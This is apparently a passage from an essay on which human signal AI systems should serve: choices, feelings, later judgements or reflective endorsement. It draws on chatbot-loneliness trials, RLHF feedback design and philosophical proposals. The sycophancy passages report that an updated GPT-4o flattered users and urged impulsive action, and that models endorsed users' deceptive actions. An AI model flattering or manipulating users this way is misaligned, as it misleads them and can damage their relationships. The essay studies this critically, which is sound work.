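Unexpectedly, people who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved, while the personal group was about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that talking to a chatbot about one's feelings may replace something more useful without being harmful in itself.

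*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the revised analysis of October 2025, none of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had.

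In both trials, changing a chatbot's style made little difference to people's psychosocial health within a month. The finding about heavy users is harder to interpret because they chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use it more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found some evidence of both. Greater use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, and people who felt less connected on a broader measure later increased their use.

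Both four-week trials asked all their participants to talk to a chatbot. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a trial of 12,365 French adults, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) instead asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as enjoyable, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

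Having to confide in a machine every day may make people notice how lonely they are, which could explain part of the result. It is a less convincing explanation for why they ate dinner alone more often. If the result is right, people can like a chatbot and be worse off for using it, even if they feel no urge to go back to it.

Another trial compared a chatbot with a human stranger. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a chatbot seemed to ease first-year students' negative moods and didn't make them lonelier, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The researchers add that chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet others.

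### What training on quick ratings rewards

Chatbot companies train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes replies, people or a program trained on people's judgements score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the scores come from first conversations, they exaggerate how much people will keep preferring a warm chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbot led by 11 points after a first conversation but by only 4 a month later.

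This exaggeration wouldn't have changed which version came out ahead in that trial. If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, the colder versions would take the lead after about 12 more conversations, but nobody has run the trial long enough to find out. The more immediate danger is that quick ratings miss effects people can't judge at the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also notes that a thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong.

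Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

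Experiments show why users' approval was a poor safeguard. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who got flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

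People preferred the flattering model and wanted to return to it, so liking and wanting agreed here, even though the model made them less inclined to make peace. Some participants may have been in the right, and the experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether their relationships suffered. Still, a company that compared users' ratings with their willingness to return would have found that the two matched, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

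### Asking people later

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot whether he was right to walk out of a family dinner. It says he was, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. A week later his sister still isn't speaking to him, and he wishes the chatbot had suggested ringing her. A rating collected then would train the model quite differently.

Waiting a week for every rating would make training very slow. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcome instead. The model gives advice, a simulation shows what might happen if the user follows it, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing that outcome. In simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, models trained this way served users' actual needs better than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

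The types of feedback differ in which kind of utility they sample:

| Feedback | When people give it | What it mainly samples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two replies | Before acting on either | Decision utility |
| Thumbs up or down | Seconds after a reply | Remembered utility of that reply, among people who bother to click |
| Reporting one's mood | During a conversation or just after it | Instant utility |
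| Rating a conversation | Minutes after it ends | Remembered utility of the conversation |
| Returning to the chatbot | Over days or weeks | Decision utility |
| Rating advice after living with the result | Days or months later | Remembered utility of a longer episode, including the consequences |
| Rating advice after a simulated result | Before anything has happened | A prediction of that later judgement |

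A later rating is subject to the usual errors of memory. Ben may judge the whole week by the worst phone call and how it ended, and he can't know what would have happened if he had followed different advice. A simulated rating depends on the simulation being accurate. It probably works best when the consequences are quick and easy to foresee, as when a shopper finds that a laptop can't run the program they bought it for. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when causes and effects unfold over many stages.

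Attachment to a chatbot is one of those harder cases. To rate a warm reply with hindsight, an evaluator would need to know how hundreds of such replies affect someone's evenings, friendships and mood over several months. One reply has little effect on these, so a simulation of what happens after one conversation would probably show that the user enjoyed it.

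## Which of these should an AI serve?

Even an AI that could measure choices, feelings and later judgements perfectly would have to decide what to do when they conflict. Suppose a man asks his household robot for a lighter. The robot knows he has given up smoking, won't enjoy the cigarette much and will regret it tomorrow. Should it bring him the lighter?

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin suggests testing any proposed target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. As a rough check, he uses a list of things many philosophers consider good for people, including pleasure, happiness, friendship, knowledge and achievement. We should doubt a target if a life could score highly on it while lacking most of these.

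### What people choose

An AI that serves people's choices leaves them in charge of their own lives. People often have good reasons that nobody has recorded, and many in the survey about sleep and careers knowingly preferred something other than their own happiness. An AI would need to know what makes people happy and how much happiness matters to them to overrule them for their own good. Kahneman and colleagues cite the danger of abused power as a reason against interference, and that danger grows when one company's system makes the same judgement about millions of people.

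Current training methods partly reflect this respect for preference. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2026) finds the idea of satisfying preferences in both reward modelling and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The hardest objection is that a choice may owe more to a cue than to the person. Ben usually reads his novel until a company sends him a notification and he switches to its feed. An AI that serves that choice is partly serving the company. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, writing for DeepMind in 2020, adds that revealed preferences can be irrational, malicious or based on false information. They can also be adaptive. People who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment, and an AI that learned from their choices would conclude that they wanted little.

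Respect for Ben's autonomy is a good reason for an AI not to stop him opening the feed, but it is no reason to send him more notifications so that he opens it more often. The argument from autonomy therefore limits what an AI may do to people, but gives it little reason to maximise decision utility.

### How people feel

Pain matters to the person who feels it even if it never affects a choice. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, describes a real case that resembles the amnesic and his toaster. Doctors often examine a patient's gut under the sedative midazolam, which stops the patient from forming memories. In a survey of German doctors, most reported that patients on midazolam had fought the procedure or that staff had to hold them down. Some patients moaned or screamed, but afterwards most remembered nothing. An AI that served only their later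 choices and ratings would have no reason to look for a less painful sedative.

This supports Kahneman's limited claim that experience is a proper standard where we have already judged that feelings matter. Hedonism goes much further, holding that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it, and that friendship or knowledge helps only by making life more pleasant. It has the advantage of explaining why such different things are good for us, and it gives an AI a single quantity to increase.

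In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected with a thought experiment about an "experience machine" that could give you any experiences you liked. You would believe that you were making friends or writing a great novel while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. If only pleasure matters, and the machine provides more of it than ordinary life, you should plug in. Many philosophers think that such a life would not be good, so Butlin is wary of any target on which it would score highly.

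A hedonist can reply that people refuse the machine because they fear it will break down, or because they are used to the life they have. To test the second explanation, suppose you learned that you had lived your whole life in the machine. If you would hesitate to leave, attachment to the familiar may explain part of your reluctance to enter.

That is a reasonable defence of hedonism as a theory of what is good for people, but it doesn't entitle an AI to plug anyone in. Similarly, a hedonist may say that the woman who gave up a day at the beach to help her brother move house sacrificed some of her own good for his. An assistant that steered her to the beach would still have failed her, because she had asked for help with the move.

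### What people are born to find rewarding

Butlin considers a less familiar target, the human reward function, which he defines as a person's innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as rewards, and injury and illness count as negative rewards. Ice cream, books and particular friends don't count, because people have to learn to value them.

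The case for targeting innate rewards is that a person's other values grow out of them and depend on circumstances. A woman who loves cricket might have loved baseball if she had grown up elsewhere. Butlin thinks a life rich in innate rewards could be good in important ways, with plenty of food, close relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement. But some researchers argue that progress in learning is itself rewarding, which would help explain why people explore and play. If so, a highly rewarding life would also include acquiring knowledge and developing abilities.

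Butlin has three doubts about this target:

- The brain produces its own reward signals. Nothing in the outside world hands a person a number, as a program's environment does, so electrodes could perhaps produce a high-reward life.
- Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same thing, life in the experience machine would score very highly. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward, this doesn't follow.
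- People may not have a single reward function. The brain seems to learn values through several systems, which may use different rewards, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice altogether.

The third doubt is the most serious for anyone building an AI. A diet drink is rewarding for its taste but not for its effect on the gut, so an AI would first have to decide which of the two counts. Even a single, accurately measured reward function would only describe what people learn from, and they may decide to live by something else. A monk may know that sex is rewarding and still take a vow of celibacy.

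### Ideas that carry feelings

Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) treats human values as learned. It defines them as concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards, and that have come to carry a good or bad feeling of their own. Someone whose friends have given her help and company may come to value friendship for its own sake. An AI would learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to their concepts and use the map to rank possible outcomes.

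Sotala objects to defining values as choices because this ignores everything that leads to the choice. He cites a game in which a child points to one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats, although they understand that they will then get only two. An observer who judged their preferences only by their choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

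Knowing the reasons for a value also helps when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little by it and it made air travel possible. A machine with only the information that people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have inferred that the change would be acceptable.

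Because of Berridge's distinction, Sotala concentrates on "liking". His preliminary conjecture is that values with a "liking" component are the ones that truly matter to us, and that "wanting" alone may be closer to an undesired compulsion. However, Berridge's "liking" is a reaction to a reward as it arrives, while the feelings on Sotala's map are about ideas. The couple who had never been on a cruise loved the idea of one, so an AI that followed the map would have booked it for them.

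Sotala also requires the AI's own actions to be consistent with the person's values. The AI must not rewrite the person's brain to produce more reward if that would go against those values. This guards well against the experience machine. But Sotala would also let an AI nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided the nudging doesn't violate their present values. After a few years, the AI might have partly shaped the values that its nudging has to satisfy. Sotala also admits that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as the smoker does.

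### What people endorse on reflection

A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Sotala cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addicted man who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* credits the economist Albert Hirschman with a similar point, that people have preferences over their preferences. If an AI served what people endorse on reflection, it could treat the smoker differently from the woman who helps her brother, because only she would stand by her choice. The standard would also come from the person rather than from a theory of happiness.

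AI systems can help people reflect. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) developed one that asks people in conversation to think about and define their values, then builds a personal reward model from the answers. They evaluated it in two studies with 30 participants in total.

What people say about their values can be unreliable, though. They may want to impress someone, or may never have thought about the question. Their considered view can also undervalue enjoyment. In the experiment with two article recommenders, people enjoyed the articles chosen to match their ideals less than those the other recommender chose.

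An AI could try to satisfy the preferences a person would have if they knew more and thought harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this works when preferences change because the person has learned something, since the later preferences are then better informed. But people also change by drifting, deliberately taking up a new way of life or adapting to an addictive environment, and then neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. Serving whatever the person prefers now could give an AI an incentive to shift those preferences. Combining the person's past, present and future preferences would require deciding how much weight to give each.

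Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore reject preferences as the target, except in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how much quality is worth to them. They propose that a general-purpose AI should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.

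They argue that companies already do something like this. The people who compare a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they want for themselves, and their judgements teach the chatbot a standard of conduct. Such a standard can also make an AI refuse to help someone who wants to hurt others. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some people are sadists, and that it is far from obvious that AI should follow human preferences.

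The good assistant is a more convincing model than an AI that maximises any one kind of utility, but it doesn't settle whether to bring the man the lighter. Respect for his autonomy is a reason to bring it, but his deeper values are a reason to at least remind him that he gave up smoking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the exact standards for society to decide. The assistant would still need to estimate what the man wants and how he will feel, so all the measurement problems remain.

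### Combining liking, wanting and approving

Another approach is to use several signals at once. *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (Nandi, 2018) distinguishes liking, wanting and approving. Approving of something means thinking one should do it because it serves one's goals or fits one's self-image. The proposal gives an example of every combination. For instance, people like, want and approve of love, but only approve of work. They like and approve of many hobbies but can rarely bring themselves to take them up.

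An AI would build three reward functions, each of which gives every situation a score. It would infer liking from people's facial expressions, wanting from their behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, and approval by asking them to rate each situation. It would then put the scores on a common scale and combine them.

Nandi lists three properties that a rule for combining them might have:

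- If one situation beats another on all three scores, it should also get the higher combined score.
- Approval should sometimes be able to veto the result.
- The rule should avoid situations where one score is far below the others.

Three possible rules are:

- Choices only: use the score for wanting and ignore the rest.
- Squared shortfalls: subtract each score from 100, square the three results, add them up and put a minus sign in front.
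- Thresholds: if the lowest of the three scores is below −5, use that score. Otherwise, if the approval score is below 0, use the approval score. Otherwise, take the average of all three.

Nandi applies them to Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. The first three columns of numbers are Nandi's, and the others follow from the rules.

| Situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Choices only | Squared shortfalls | Thresholds |
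|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 | 20 | −27,525 | −10 |
| Bob sees sugar and resists | 0 | −20 | 5 | −20 | −33,425 | −20 |
| Bob doesn't see sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −29,025 | 1.67 |

The first two rules favour eating the sugar, and the third favours keeping it out of sight. With the same information about Bob, a household robot would offer him biscuits under one rule and hide them under another.

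The choice of scale matters as much as the rule. If we halve all the scores for wanting, they still match the order in which Bob's choices rank the three situations. But under the squared rule, eating the sugar then scores −29,225, so not seeing it comes out best. Nandi says that the scores need a common scale, but Bob's face, choices and statements don't determine how many units of approval equal one unit of wanting.

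Nandi says the threshold rule has all three properties, but it can violate the first. Suppose one situation scores −4 for liking, −4 for wanting and −1 for approving. Its approval is below 0, so its combined score is −1. Another situation scores −3, −3 and 0. It is better on every measure, but its combined score is lower, because the rule now takes the average, which is −2.

The signals also overlap. Nandi uses "wanting" in Berridge's sense, but inverse reinforcement learning recovers decision utility, which also reflects plans and principles. If Bob refuses a biscuit because he approves of his diet, his approval affects the scores for both approving and wanting. More generally, *The heterogeneity of human value types* argues that utility theory can't represent the differences between values that depend on different psychological mechanisms, such as emotions, social norms and taboos.

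### Does "wanting" without "liking" count for anything?

Nandi's first rule would give people whatever they "want" most, even if they get no pleasure from it. Tomasik thinks this is wrong for people with uncontrollable cravings, and quotes the economist Robin Hanson's remark that "wanting without liking is hell". He suggests that libertarians, economists and some preference utilitarians may care more about what someone wants, whether or not it brings pleasure. But their view is most persuasive for wanting in the ordinary sense, where a person has a goal and could defend it, and much less persuasive for the urge that a lighter triggers in someone who has given up smoking.

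Such an urge can still matter indirectly. Resisting it may be unpleasant, which counts towards experienced utility. Strong pursuit with little "liking" can also suggest that something is good for the person in the long run, if Dayan is right that "liking" is only a preliminary estimate of a thing's worth. So an AI shouldn't dismiss what someone pursues just because they show little pleasure when they get it.

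This disagreement has large consequences for product design. If satisfying an urge is good in itself, a company could benefit people by creating urges and then satisfying them. If it isn't, the notification that gives Ben an urge to open his feed does him no good unless he enjoys or values what he finds there.

### Does unfelt "liking" count?

An AI that learned from faces would reward any reaction of the right kind, even one the person didn't feel. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. He says sentience is arguably enough to give a being moral status, and may be necessary for it. If only conscious feelings matter, a smile that the person doesn't feel has no value in itself.

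Tomasik is less sure that we can draw this line. He thinks consciousness comes in degrees, and that parts of the brain may be conscious in a crude way even though the whole person can't report it. If so, a reaction the person doesn't feel might still matter a little. He also suspects we would care less about "liking" if it occurred without the rest of a mind around it.

The issue makes little practical difference for an adult like Ben, who can say whether he enjoyed something. It matters more for infants and animals, because we can't ask them which of their reactions they felt.

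### Who decides when the signals conflict?

Nandi suggests several ways to choose a rule for combining the scores, but most of them favour one signal from the start. Asking people which rule they want makes their statements decisive. Giving more weight to whichever signal the AI measures most accurately would probably favour choices, because companies have many records of them. Fitting the rule to people's satisfaction in hindsight favours remembered utility.

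*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a scheme in which a person's values can endorse or reject one another, but a value's endorsement of itself is ignored. Bob's concern for his health could therefore reduce the influence of his craving, and the craving couldn't offset this by endorsing itself. This partly matches how people see their own urges. But Bob's love of good food might count just as strongly against his diet, and the result would then depend on how much weight each value had at the start.

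People also disagree with themselves over time. Suppose Bob tells his assistant on Sunday not to order biscuits that week, then asks for some on Tuesday night. Refusing would overrule him, but obeying at once would make Sunday's instruction pointless. If Bob had agreed to it in advance, the assistant could instead offer to place the order an hour later unless he cancels it. An urge that depends on a cue may fade once the cue has gone, as the rats' lever-pressing did when the light went out, whereas a real change of mind should last. Many phone users would probably accept such an arrangement, since many people in the digital addiction study set limits on themselves without being paid to.

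### Should the machine average, ask or hold back?

When two signals disagree, at least one of them must be misleading about what the person prefers. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to the cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that an AI treat the conflict as a reason to be uncertain about what she wants.

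They also imagine an assistant that has to book Alice a flight. She has said she wants the shortest one, but in the past she has usually chosen cheaper ones. The assistant represents what she said by counting each hour as nine times as bad as each dollar, and represents her past choices by doing the reverse. The last column of the table adds the two scores.

| Flight | Score from what she said | Score from her past choices | Sum |
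|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

An assistant that added the scores would confidently book the five-hour flight, though it isn't the best option according to either source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant consider all four flights possible and ask Alice before booking.

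Sometimes an AI has to act before it can ask. In one simulated kitchen, a robot can turn flour into dough and then make either cake or toast, but it can't reverse any step. One source of information about Alice's preferences favours cake and the other favours toast. The best plan is to make the dough, which is useful for both, and stop before making either. The robot does this by penalising any action that would make it harder to satisfy one of the preferences Alice might have.

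How much the robot should hold back depends on how much it distrusts its sources. Suppose one source assigns cake a value of 3, the other assigns toast a value of 3, and both assign pasta a value of 1. If one source is entirely right, pasta is never the best choice and the robot should make dough. But if each source may be wrong about its favourite, Alice might want neither cake nor toast. The robot should then save the flour, because it can't make pasta from dough.

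One of their methods looks for preferences that would explain a mixture of the behaviour each source recommends. Acting on any of those preferences is guaranteed to be no worse for Alice than following the less accurate of the two sources. This guarantee is weak if one source is very wrong, and the experiments used only a very simple environment in which the robot sometimes did nothing.

Asking also has drawbacks. Few people would want an assistant that asked about every biscuit, so it makes sense to save questions for decisions that are important or hard to undo. Many systems also can't wait for an answer. When Ben reaches the end of a video, the app has to do something, and starting the next one automatically is a decision too. The closest equivalent to stopping at the dough would be to turn autoplay off, so that Ben has to choose whether to watch another video or go back to his book.
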